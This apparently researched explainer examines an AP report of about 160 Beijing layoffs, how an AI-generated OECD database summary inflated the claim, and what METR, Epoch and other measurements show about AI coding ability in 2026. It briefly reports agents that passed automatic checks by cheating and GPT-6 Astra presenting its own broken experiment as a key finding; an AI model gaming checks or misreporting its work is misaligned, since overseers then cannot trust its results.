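# The layoff of about 160 workers in Beijing after a manager asked whether AI could replace programmers

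## What was reported, and what was left out?

By mid-July 2026, an employer in Beijing had laid off Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old computer programmer, and about 160 of his colleagues. Two weeks earlier, Fei's boss had asked him whether artificial intelligence could soon replace humans in coding jobs. Everything publicly known about the episode comes from one story by the American news agency Associated Press (AP), Chan and Fu's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026). The AP published it on 24 August 2026, and outlets in several countries reprinted it.

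Fei takes up only a small part of the AP report. Reporters Chan Ho-Him and Fu Ting opened with him, then moved on to a translator in Chengdu, a scriptwriter, a chemistry teacher and several economists and analysts. They were writing about the Chinese job market at a time when the government wants AI in every industry and young people already have trouble finding work. They wrote that urban unemployment is around 5%, and roughly three times that for people aged 16 to 24 who are not students.

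Chan and Fu never say that the boss's question led to the large layoff that followed, though against that background it looks as if it did. They put the two events side by side, called the result "an increasingly common scenario", and left the reader to draw the connection.

### One story under several headlines

The business magazine Fortune ran the same text as Chan and Fu's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026). It kept the AP byline and wrote a new headline, so the Fortune article and the AP report are one source. The other copies are not separate sources either. Deccan Chronicle's *Workers In China Fear Being Replaced Amid Rising AI Impact On Jobs* (2026) credits the Indian agency PTI and opens with a photograph of aluminium workers in Anhui province. Naharnet's *China workers worry over being replaced* (2026), from a Lebanese news site, has the byline of the site's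 own newsdesk. As far as anyone can tell, only the AP looked into the layoffs, though the number of search results could suggest that half a dozen newsrooms did.

The headlines differ more than the text does. In the AP's own headline, workers "worry over being replaced". The Daily News in Michigan ran a firmer headline, *Workers in China feel the impact of AI* (2026), which omits the worry. Fortune's headline features Fei, who is in the article's first paragraph, but drops "about" before the number 160 and "soon" from the boss's question. Dropping "about" hardly matters, but dropping "soon" matters a little, because a boss who asks whether AI could soon replace programmers wants a forecast, while one who asks whether AI could replace them may be considering immediate cuts. Fortune's body text keeps both words.

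The AP released the story at 11:42 a.m. on 24 August, Beijing time. Newsday's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) and ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) are both dated 23 August because it was still that evening in New York. Fortune followed about ten and a half hours later.

The reports give no date for the layoff. The AP photographer Andy Wong photographed Fei at his home in Beijing on 13 July, and the captions in Newsday already describe Fei as a former software engineer. The layoff therefore came no later than 13 July, and the boss's question no later than the end of June. The reports don't establish the earliest possible date for either. Fei told the reporters that he was on a career break, which could mean three weeks or most of a year.

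### What Fei and his bosses thought

Until recently, Chan and Fu wrote, Fei had doubted that AI could do programming work perfectly, "even though his bosses thought it was close enough". He told the AP he now thinks that the jobs of mid-level coders are "essentially replaceable in most of the cases", and that people have to use AI because everyone else is using it.

The reporters don't quote any boss, so the bosses' opinion is second-hand and most likely comes from Fei. Their opinion is about the quality of the work, and judging work "close enough" to perfect is different from deciding to let people go. Fei limits his own claim to mid-level programmers and to most cases, and in the quotes, he never says that AI took his job.

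"Until recently" doesn't make clear whether he changed his mind before or after losing his job. If he changed it while still employed, his opinion is based on what he saw the tools do at work. If he changed it afterward, the layoff itself may have persuaded him, in which case his opinion is weak evidence about the tools.

### The missing facts

Chan and Fu do not name the company, its sector or its size. They do not say when the layoffs happened or what reason, if any, managers gave the staff. They do not break the 160 down by occupation, so programmers could be nearly all of them or a couple of dozen. They do not mention severance pay, a dispute or any comment from the employer, and they do not say whether they asked for comment. The story does not mention the 160 colleagues again after its second sentence. It does report that Fei makes short videos that do not earn him a living.

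The most damaging omission is probably the size of Fei's employer. Chan and Fu report that about 160 workers were laid off, but not how many the company employed. If it had 300 employees, it cut about half its staff and one would look first at its sales for an explanation, whereas a company of 30,000 may have dropped a single product. Chan and Fu did supply this kind of figure for another person in the same article, the scriptwriter Wang Zhicheng, who resigned from an educational video company after its parent laid off roughly half of its 13 scriptwriters.

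The word "colleagues" covers testers, designers, salespeople and office staff as well as programmers, but the boss asked only about coding jobs. If most of the 160 did other work, then whether AI can write software has little to do with most of the layoff.

The AP reporters also give few details of the conversation. They do not tell us what Fei answered, or whether the boss was asking the whole team, making small talk or preparing a list of people to lay off. It is also unclear whether the boss had any part in the decision. He or she may have ordered the layoffs, carried them out for someone higher up, or been laid off too. The report is compatible with all of these possibilities, and each would give the boss's question a different weight as evidence.

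Other coverage in English or Chinese does not appear to fill any of these gaps. No outlet seems to have identified the employer or found a second worker from the same layoff. The AP's photo captions add the date of 13 July but nothing about the company. Wu Jia, an AP video producer in Beijing, contributed to the story, but no AP video with further details has turned up.

The silence is less unusual than it may seem to readers used to American layoffs, which companies often announce in a press release. *AI 写了 90% 代码，大厂程序员的煎熬时刻* (2026), a long article published on 1 July by the Chinese business outlet 晚点LatePost, drew on interviews with more than ten programmers at the country's big internet companies. It reported that no Chinese company had publicly announced layoffs on the ground that AI had replaced people. It also described cuts that June at the shopping platform Shopee, the travel site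 Fliggy and the delivery company Meituan, with 30 June as the last working day for many. Nothing links Fei to any of these companies, although the dates would fit, as they would for many others.

Fei, a programmer, is very likely the only source for the account. The basic facts are probably right, since he gave his name, let a photographer into his home and described a layoff that 160 other people could contradict. But he would know what his boss asked him and when he lost his job much better than he would know why the company cut the other 160.

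### How the claim grew

The largest change to the story appeared in AI-generated text published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that also works on AI policy. The OECD runs a public database of harms connected with AI, and its entry on the AP report, *AI Adoption in China Leads to Widespread Job Losses and Worker Anxiety*, is dated 24 August. A label marks both the summary and the explanation beneath it as AI-generated. The entry differs from the AP text in at least six places.

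| Chan and Fu | OECD entry | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "about 160 of his colleagues" | "over 160 colleagues" | An estimate became a minimum |
| AI "supported by government policies" | adoption "driven by government policies" | Support became the driving force |
| AI is pushing people out of jobs "or leaving them afraid that it might" | "realized harm rather than potential harm" | The people who are only afraid dropped out |
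| A boss's question, then a layoff two weeks later | laid off "as AI replaces human roles" | A sequence became an explanation |
| Nothing about labour rights or any breach of law | "labor rights violations" | The accusation is new |
| No sector for Fei's employer | "IT infrastructure and hosting" | The industry label is new |

The fourth row is the serious one, and the model and the reporters share the blame for it. Chan and Fu, the AP reporters, wrote that AI is pushing people out of their jobs and presented Fei's experience as a common scenario while AI reshapes the job market. They did not write that AI had replaced these particular workers, but the summary includes that claim. A hurried human reader would very likely have summed up the story in the same way.

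Nothing in the AP report supports the charge about labour rights. The closest it comes is citing an International Labour Organization finding that women face a higher risk than men of losing work to AI. The OECD entry's explanation lists "layoffs and reduced pay" as harms to workers and labour rights, but the reduced pay comes from a different person, the Chengdu translator, who was talking about rates in his own trade.

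How the database works is a better clue. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in a version from September 2025, describes the process. A news service gathers clusters of articles that touch on AI. Language models classify each cluster as an "incident" if AI has led to actual harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could, or neither. Another model then writes the title and summary from the three highest-ranked articles, each from a different outlet. The details may have changed by August 2026, since the entry uses some newer categories.

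Under the OECD definition, an incident must involve one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. Job loss is not itself on the list. The entry probably refers to labour rights because a model classified the layoff as an incident and that was the closest category. The definition requires a breach of "applicable law", but the entry does not mention a law.

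The rule of three articles from three outlets will be a safeguard for many events, but it can fail completely with a wire story, because the three outlets may all have printed the same text. The explanation in the entry refers throughout to "the article", in the singular.

The OECD warns readers that it does not check the accuracy of the news it collects, and it asks them not to report the page's contents as the views of the organisation or its members. Those warnings tend to get lost when someone copies the line into a slide or counts incidents by country. A programmer's recollection of a conversation is then presented, under the OECD's name, as a case of AI violating the rights of more than 160 workers.

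The same entry describes the AI systems as being "in active use". That is true of China as a whole, but Chan and Fu do not report whether anyone at Fei's employer used AI to write software, or which product the boss had in mind. In mid-2026, the question was probably about AI coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. A programmer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, changes it, tests the changes and tries again if something fails.

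Yu Min, an engineer at Amazon in Seattle, described a typical session with an AI agent to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 for *造物的反噬，AI率先终结程序员* (2026). He explains what the new code should do. The agent reads the relevant parts of the company's code and replies with about ten questions about the design. Yu answers them, waits a little, and gets the finished code.

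## Could AI do these programmers' work in 2026?

By mid-2026, AI could do much of a mid-level programmer's coding if someone described each task well and checked the result, but it could not do the whole job. Programmers could still lose their jobs, because an employer can need fewer people without automating anyone's job completely.

### What a coding agent does, and what it leaves to people

An AI coding agent consists of a language model, which can only read and write text, and an ordinary program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools for opening files, searching the code, changing lines and running commands. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of budget.

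An online shop might refund too much when a customer returns an item bought with a coupon. A programmer pastes the complaint into an AI coding agent, which finds the refund code, reads it and the files around it, and writes a short plan. The agent writes a test that reproduces the fault, changes the calculation and runs all of the shop's tests. One test now fails because the monthly accounts relied on the old figure. The agent reads the error message, corrects the accounts code and reruns the tests, which all pass.

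The tests let the agent find many of its own mistakes without a person watching. AI companies also use automatic checking in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for right answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this training with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

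Passing the tests only means that the code does what the tests check. Nothing in the code can settle whether the customer should get the coupon back as well as the money, so someone has to ask the people who run the shop. Someone also has to review the change before it reaches customers. If the refunds go wrong on the busiest shopping day of the year, a person has to find out why, repair the damage and explain it to the boss. Even in the smooth session that Yu Min described, the agent asked about ten questions before it wrote the code, and Yu had to know the answers.

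The time programmers spend on this other work varies a lot. A senior engineer may spend nearly all week on it, but a junior who turns other people's specifications into code does little of it.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measurements of AI's coding ability come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. For each model it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because it was hard to tell from ordinary test scores what a model could do in the real world.

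METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

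Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed the automatic check by cheating, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, chosen for illustration, a model would have a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a three-hour task and 23% for a 40-hour task. These hours measure how hard the task is, and the agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

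| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The May figure, from a test METR ran in March, was the latest METR had published when Fei lost his job. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The February figure of 12 hours is even less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put its interval at 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and wrote that she did not take the figure literally.

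The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. METR considers anything above 16 hours on that set unreliable. It therefore added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported the 27-hour figure. The update also found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The figures in the table fit that pace fairly well, since going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the 20 months between the two reports takes about five doublings, or one every four months.

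*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports the trend more than the individual horizon estimates. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

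A model with a 12-hour horizon probably couldn't do a day and a half of Fei's work. METR's contractors had never seen the code, so METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same product for years might finish a 12-hour task in a morning. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

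An agent that fails half the time also tends to fail repeatedly on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer using such an agent would first have to find out which tasks it always fails, and would still need someone to do them.

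Fei's employer may not have had models as good as those in the table. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China. A Beijing company that followed the rules would have used Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If the lag in coding was similar in June, the employer had a model about as good as Opus 4.5, with its five hours. That is a guess, since cybersecurity is only partly coding and Chinese staff may have reached American models through resellers.

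### Tests on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to get closer to a real job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff scored the results against a list of what good work must include, as they would for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

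Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes, so the score does not mean the models did two-thirds of a job. They may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

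One of the mistakes shows why checking takes time. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the write-up alone could easily have believed it. To catch the error, someone had to look at how the experiment worked, which is much of the labour the AI was supposed to save.

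Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

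Most of Epoch's employees are not programmers, which limits how far the results apply to Fei. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Coders who mostly get small, well-specified tasks therefore have more reason to be worried by the chart example than reassured by the 65% figure.

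The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each AI-made product with the one a paid professional delivered, and count a success only if the AI's work is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reported that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, the
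month of the AP's photograph of Fei. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July rate, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. So models that could do hours of well-defined coding work failed on at least five out of six freelance projects. But the test covers architecture, animation, audio, video and 3D design as well as web applications, so a model with a low overall score may still be a good programmer.

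AI companies' records of their own work are closer to Fei's situation than METR's tests are, and they show AI performing worse. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. The writer Ramez Naam estimated the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using OpenAI and Google figures for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The central estimates for internal work were roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Using a general index of AI ability, Naam estimated that METR's trend implied 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

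Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. When Naam matched his estimates to the models that the companies had measured, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in how quickly people work. If an OpenAI engineer who knows the code needs 20 minutes for a task that would take METR's contractor two hours, the task counts as much shorter at OpenAI. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But it is hard to explain all of a thirtyfold gap in these ways, and Fei's boss would have been unwise to base staffing decisions on METR's chart.

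The boss asked whether AI could *soon* replace human coders, so the trend matters more than any single score. Horizons on checkable tasks were doubling about every four months. In the Epoch tests, if the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month. The evidence at the end of June 2026 suggested that AI could not do the whole job, but could quite possibly do most of the coding within a year or so. The bosses' reported opinion that AI was "close enough" was defensible for small, well-described tasks, but too generous for a programmer's whole job.

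### How many programmers would a team still need?

Faster coding does not translate directly into fewer coders. Let c be the share of a team's working time that goes into coding, and let AI make coding s times faster. To produce the same amount of software, the team then needs this fraction of its former labour:

(1 − c) + c/s

The first term is the work that AI does not speed up, such as meetings, requirements and dealing with failures, and the second is the coding, which now takes less time. If a team of 100 spends half its time coding (c = 0.5) and AI makes coding three times faster (s = 3), the sum is 0.5 + 0.167, so about 67 people are enough. If checking and repairing the AI's code takes another 10% of the team's original working time, the team needs 77 people.

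These savings depend on demand for software not growing. If software gets cheaper to make, the company may commission projects it used to consider too expensive. If demand grows by half, the team that needed 67 people will need 100 again. If reviewing grows along with it, the team that needed 77 will need 115, more than it had before AI.

The table repeats the calculation for teams that spend less or more of their time coding. Each team again starts with 100 people and codes three times faster.

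| Share of time spent coding | Same demand | Same demand, with review | Demand up by half | Demand up by half, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 | 97 | 130 | 145 |
| 50% | 67 | 77 | 100 | 115 |
| 80% | 47 | 57 | 70 | 85 |

The bottom row is probably closest to the mid-level coders whom Fei called mostly replaceable. If they spend 80% of their time coding, even a 50% rise in demand leaves work for only 70 or 85 of them. The top row is more like senior engineers, and AI hardly reduces their number unless demand stays flat.

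The formula also shows a limit to what better AI can do. Even if coding took no time, the team that spends half its time on other things would still need 50 people. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about speeding up part of a calculation. It is a reason to be careful with figures such as the 90% of code in the headline of LatePost's July article, because AI could write every line while programmers still spent half their time on other work.

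The value of s is harder to estimate than it looks, because a model might speed up some tasks and always fail at others. If an agent does half of the coding ten times faster and is no help with the other half, the average speed-up is only about 1.8, because the second half takes as long as before. Our team of 100 would then need 78 people before any review, while someone who had watched only the fast half might expect to need 55.

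One estimate from inside a company looks much higher. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Faster coding alone could double the output of a team that spends half its time coding only if the coding took no time. So if the estimate meant twice the output per person, either coding takes up more than half of the work at Anthropic, or AI is also speeding up other parts, such as designing and analysing experiments. But progress in AI also depends on computing power and good ideas, so it is a poor measure of how much each programmer produces. Applying the figure to an employer in Beijing would be rash, especially one using weaker models.

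The formula leaves out the cost of the AI, which can be high when agents run all day, and the months a team may need to learn to use them well. It treats people as interchangeable, but a company that cuts the only person who understands its payment system may lose more than one-hundredth of its capacity. It also leaves out training. Junior programmers learn by doing the simple coding that agents now do best, so a company that stops hiring them may run short of experienced reviewers a few years later.

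The size of the cut also depends on the company's sales. A company with growing sales could keep all 100 people and build more, while one with falling sales might lay off 33 or 50 whether or not its programmers use AI.

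## Did AI cause the layoffs?

Nobody outside the company can tell whether AI caused the layoffs, because the known events fit several causes. AI probably had some part in the managers' thinking, as it did at many Chinese technology companies in 2026, but there is no evidence that the company would have kept its staff if AI had not existed.

AI caused a person's layoff if the company would have kept that person without it. By this test, one round of layoffs can have several causes. Suppose the company would have laid off 100 people anyway because of falling sales, and it laid off another 60 because AI let it manage without them. AI then caused 60 of the 160 job losses, though perhaps nobody could identify which 60.

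### Four explanations

AI may have already taken over the programmers' work before the layoffs. In that case, the employer was using AI coding agents by early summer, its programmers had less to do, and it dismissed the ones it no longer needed. Good evidence would be records of the tools in use, and a product that kept improving after the programmers left without being replaced. Such evidence sometimes comes out when a worker sues. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei, whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his work. For Fei's employer, Chan and Fu offer only the bosses' opinion that AI was "close enough". The boss's question also counts against this explanation, since a boss whose programmers had already lost their work to AI would have had little reason to ask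 whether it could happen "soon".

Managers may instead have cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work soon. Evidence for this would include a budget for fewer programmers next year, a hiring freeze, or new contracts for AI tools. If the forecast turned out wrong, the company might start rehiring a few months later. The boss's question fits this explanation best, since the boss was asking for a forecast. But Chan and Fu do not report that anyone acted on the answer, and cutting jobs on this basis would have been risky, given how much of a programmer's job AI could not yet do.

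A third possibility is that the company needed to save money and AI made the layoffs easier to defend. Evidence for this would include falling revenue, cuts to offices and advertising, or layoffs among people whose work AI could not do. Chan and Fu don't report on the employer's finances, but they describe a slowing economy, a long housing downturn and consumers who spend less because they fear for their jobs. Many companies therefore had reason to cut costs.

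A company can also spend so much on AI that it runs short of money and lays people off. AI is then a cause of the layoffs even if it does none of the work of the people who leave. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026) describes American technology companies cutting staff to free money for AI infrastructure.

Finally, the question and the layoff may have been unrelated. The manager may have asked after reading about a new model, while head office was already preparing to close a product. Evidence that the layoff was decided before the conversation, or that few of the 160 workers wrote software, would support this explanation. Chan and Fu provide neither, but their story doesn't rule it out.

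The layoff came two weeks after the boss spoke to Fei. A company would struggle to choose about 160 people, work out their severance pay and get the plan approved in that time, so the layoff was probably already in preparation when they spoke, whether or not the boss knew. The conversation is therefore unlikely to have set the layoff in motion, although a reader could easily take Fortune's headline to mean that it did. The conversation could still reflect the reasoning behind the existing plan.

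How much the question should change anyone's mind depends on how often bosses asked it when no AI-driven layoff was coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts this as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the question if AI caused the layoff ÷ chance of the question if it did not)

Suppose that, before considering the manager's question, there is a 25% chance that AI caused the layoff. If 80% of bosses planning an AI-driven layoff would ask a programmer whether AI could replace programmers, and 40% of other bosses would, the question raises that chance to 40%. If 70% of other bosses would ask, the chance rises only to about 28%. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be closer to the truth because AI coding was a very common subject at software companies in mid-2026.

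The way reporters find their subjects weakens the evidence further. Chan and Fu were writing about AI and jobs, so a programmer with a story like Fei's was much more likely to get into the article than one whose boss had never mentioned AI. Some of the programmers who lost their jobs in China that summer must have had a conversation like Fei's by chance.

It seems most likely that managers needed to save money and thought AI would let them do it safely, which combines the second and third explanations. This is a guess based mostly on the word "soon" and on what other Chinese companies were doing.

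### Quiet layoffs

In June 2026 Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were cutting jobs in small batches to get the benefits of AI without attracting the government's attention. Its reporters interviewed nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising. The report, which the Daily Herald republished as *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, opens with Liu, a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou. Her employer ordered staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread very quickly in China in 2026. The company began dismissing contractors in March and also started hiring fewer graduates.

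Liu thought OpenClaw led to dismissals because workers write the steps of their jobs into it, and once every step is there, the company "can basically" fire them. Her account is better evidence than Fei's because it includes a named tool, an order to use it and a way for the tool to take over the work. But Liu did not know how many people her employer had dismissed, and she was guessing at its reasons, as Fei would have to guess at his employer's.

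A senior manager at a big Chinese financial technology company, who was closer to the decisions, told Reuters that every big technology company in China was restructuring, and that AI had largely replaced marketing jobs and front-end jobs (building the parts of a website or app that users see). An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division said cuts had begun in parts of the company and would probably continue gradually, partly by not replacing people who left. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

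AI can also affect who loses a job without changing how many people do. An engineer at another large Chinese technology company told Reuters that in March his manager had begun ranking employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The manager planned to use the ranking in performance reviews and promotions. If such a company later cut staff because of poor sales, someone who rarely used AI might be the first to go. A high token count doesn't show good work, since an employee can run an agent all day and accomplish little.

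The clearest case of AI replacing workers in the Reuters report was outside software, at a studio that makes micro dramas, very short video series for phones. A producer there had worked in a production department of 30 to 40 people. After the studio switched to AI-generated actors and sets, each group shrank to about ten, with only two people left to film live action. Because the cuts followed this change in production, there is little doubt that AI played a part in them.

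The evidence from hiring is mixed. Liu's employer hired fewer graduates, but CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026) reported that Ant Group and Baidu launched large recruitment drives that March. Technical jobs made up 85% of the openings in Ant's campus recruitment, and more than 70% of those were directly related to AI. A company can therefore need more engineers but have no job for a 40-year-old who writes ordinary business software.

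Chen (2026) explains in the South China Morning Post article *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* that Chinese technology workers have long dreaded *youhua*, or "optimisation", which is what companies call layoffs. In late May, chat screenshots spread online claiming that Meituan would cut up to half of its product jobs by the end of June. Meituan quickly denied it. The June cuts at Meituan that LatePost reported do not contradict the denial if they were smaller than the rumour claimed.

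Recruiters and insiders told Chen that companies including Baidu and Xiaomi had also been trimming their teams. According to Chen, employees used to worry about performing well enough and now worry that AI could do their jobs. This is good evidence of what employees fear but weaker evidence of why companies let people go, because managers use "optimisation" for cuts of every kind.

A layoff of about 160 people at once does not fit the pattern of quiet job cuts well. Companies attract less attention when they lay off staff in small batches, drop contractors, who often do not count as their own staff, or stop hiring graduates. When 160 people leave together, they can compare what managers told them, and any of them can call a journalist. Large cuts also bring extra legal duties, which gives companies another reason to keep cuts small.

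A cut this sudden looks more like the end of a product, an office or a contract. Asia Times describes a sudden cut at the computer maker Lenovo, where Shanghai staff joined an online meeting they expected to be a briefing. It ended with a two-minute recorded message about plans to shrink the software, firmware and operating-system teams in China. Asia Times reports this under the heading "Relocation to India", so Lenovo apparently cut the jobs to have programmers in a cheaper country do the work.

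Fei's layoff would fit the quiet pattern better if his employer had tens of thousands of staff, which would make 160 a small batch. It would also fit if the 160 were contractors whose client had ended an agreement, but Chan and Fu do not specify what kind of contract Fei had. The layoff was quiet in one respect, since the employer does not appear to have announced it.

### Where the 130,000 figure came from

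Chan and Fu write that Chinese technology giants have "cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly due to AI". They give no source, and "restructured" could include people who only changed teams. A larger, more precise figure was already circulating by then.

The OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption* (6 July 2026) is another AI-generated entry in the database that later added Fei's story. According to its summary, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu cut around 130,000 jobs in 18 months, "primarily due to rapid AI adoption and automation". Both entries are labelled "IT infrastructure and hosting", but Meituan is best known for food delivery, so the label doesn't help identify Fei's employer.

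Three days later the Indian news agency IANS attributed the figure to the Daily Mirror, a newspaper in Sri Lanka. Telangana Today's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026) carries the IANS text (a lakh is 100,000). It first reports "nearly" 130,000 jobs lost over the past year, then "more than" 130,000 over 18 months. IANS does not explain how the Daily Mirror arrived at the total, and gives figures for only two of the five companies: Alibaba's headcount fell by about 66,000, and Baidu cut nearly 10,000 jobs. It does not break down the remaining 54,000 or so among Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan.

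No earlier source for the total has turned up. A month later, IANS's *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026) again cited an outside report, this time for the claim that AI tools were rapidly replacing programmers.

Alibaba accounts for about half of the 130,000, if the Daily Mirror included the company's fall in headcount. In its filings with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Alibaba reported 194,320 employees at the end of 2024 (Alibaba, 2025) and 128,197 a year later, which is the 34% fall that the Daily Mirror cited.

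| Date | Alibaba employees | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2024 | 204,891 | |
| 30 September 2024 | 197,991 | −6,900 |
| 31 December 2024 | 194,320 | −3,671 |
| 31 March 2025 | 124,320 | −70,000 |
| 30 September 2025 | 126,661 | +2,341 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128,197 | +1,536 |
| 31 March 2026 | 131,462 | +3,265 |
| 30 June 2026 | 132,165 | +703 |

The whole 34% fall in Alibaba's headcount happened in the first three months of 2025. In February, Alibaba completed the sale of Sun Art, a chain of hypermarkets, and stopped including its staff in the count. Alibaba attributed the drop in the year to March 2025 mainly to that sale, "partly offset by new hires". The employee counts do not separate Sun Art's workers from the rest, so the exact share cannot be calculated, but the sale probably explains nearly all of the fall. Sun Art's workers left the count because their company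 changed owners, which does not in itself mean that anyone was laid off.

In March 2026, before the 130,000 figure appeared, Invezz (2026) reported that much of the reduction followed Alibaba's exit from physical shops, including the department-store chain Intime.

After the sale, Alibaba's headcount rose by 7,845 in 15 months, while coding agents were becoming good enough to worry programmers. The increase does not prove that Alibaba kept its programmers. The company could have dismissed 5,000 of them in the second quarter of 2026, hired 5,703 other people and still reported that quarter's increase of 703. The filings are therefore compatible with the cuts that the engineer in its cloud division described, but not with the idea that AI shrank the company by a third.

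Alibaba's profits were shrinking, although the Daily Mirror also found the layoffs unsettling because, in its account, they were happening while profits grew. Alibaba's net income fell by 66% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier, and by 75% in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, the company spent about 68 billion yuan ($10 billion) on capital investment, and more cash left the business than came in, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure. A company in that position has a strong motive to pay for AI by cutting staff, but Alibaba's total headcount rose slightly.

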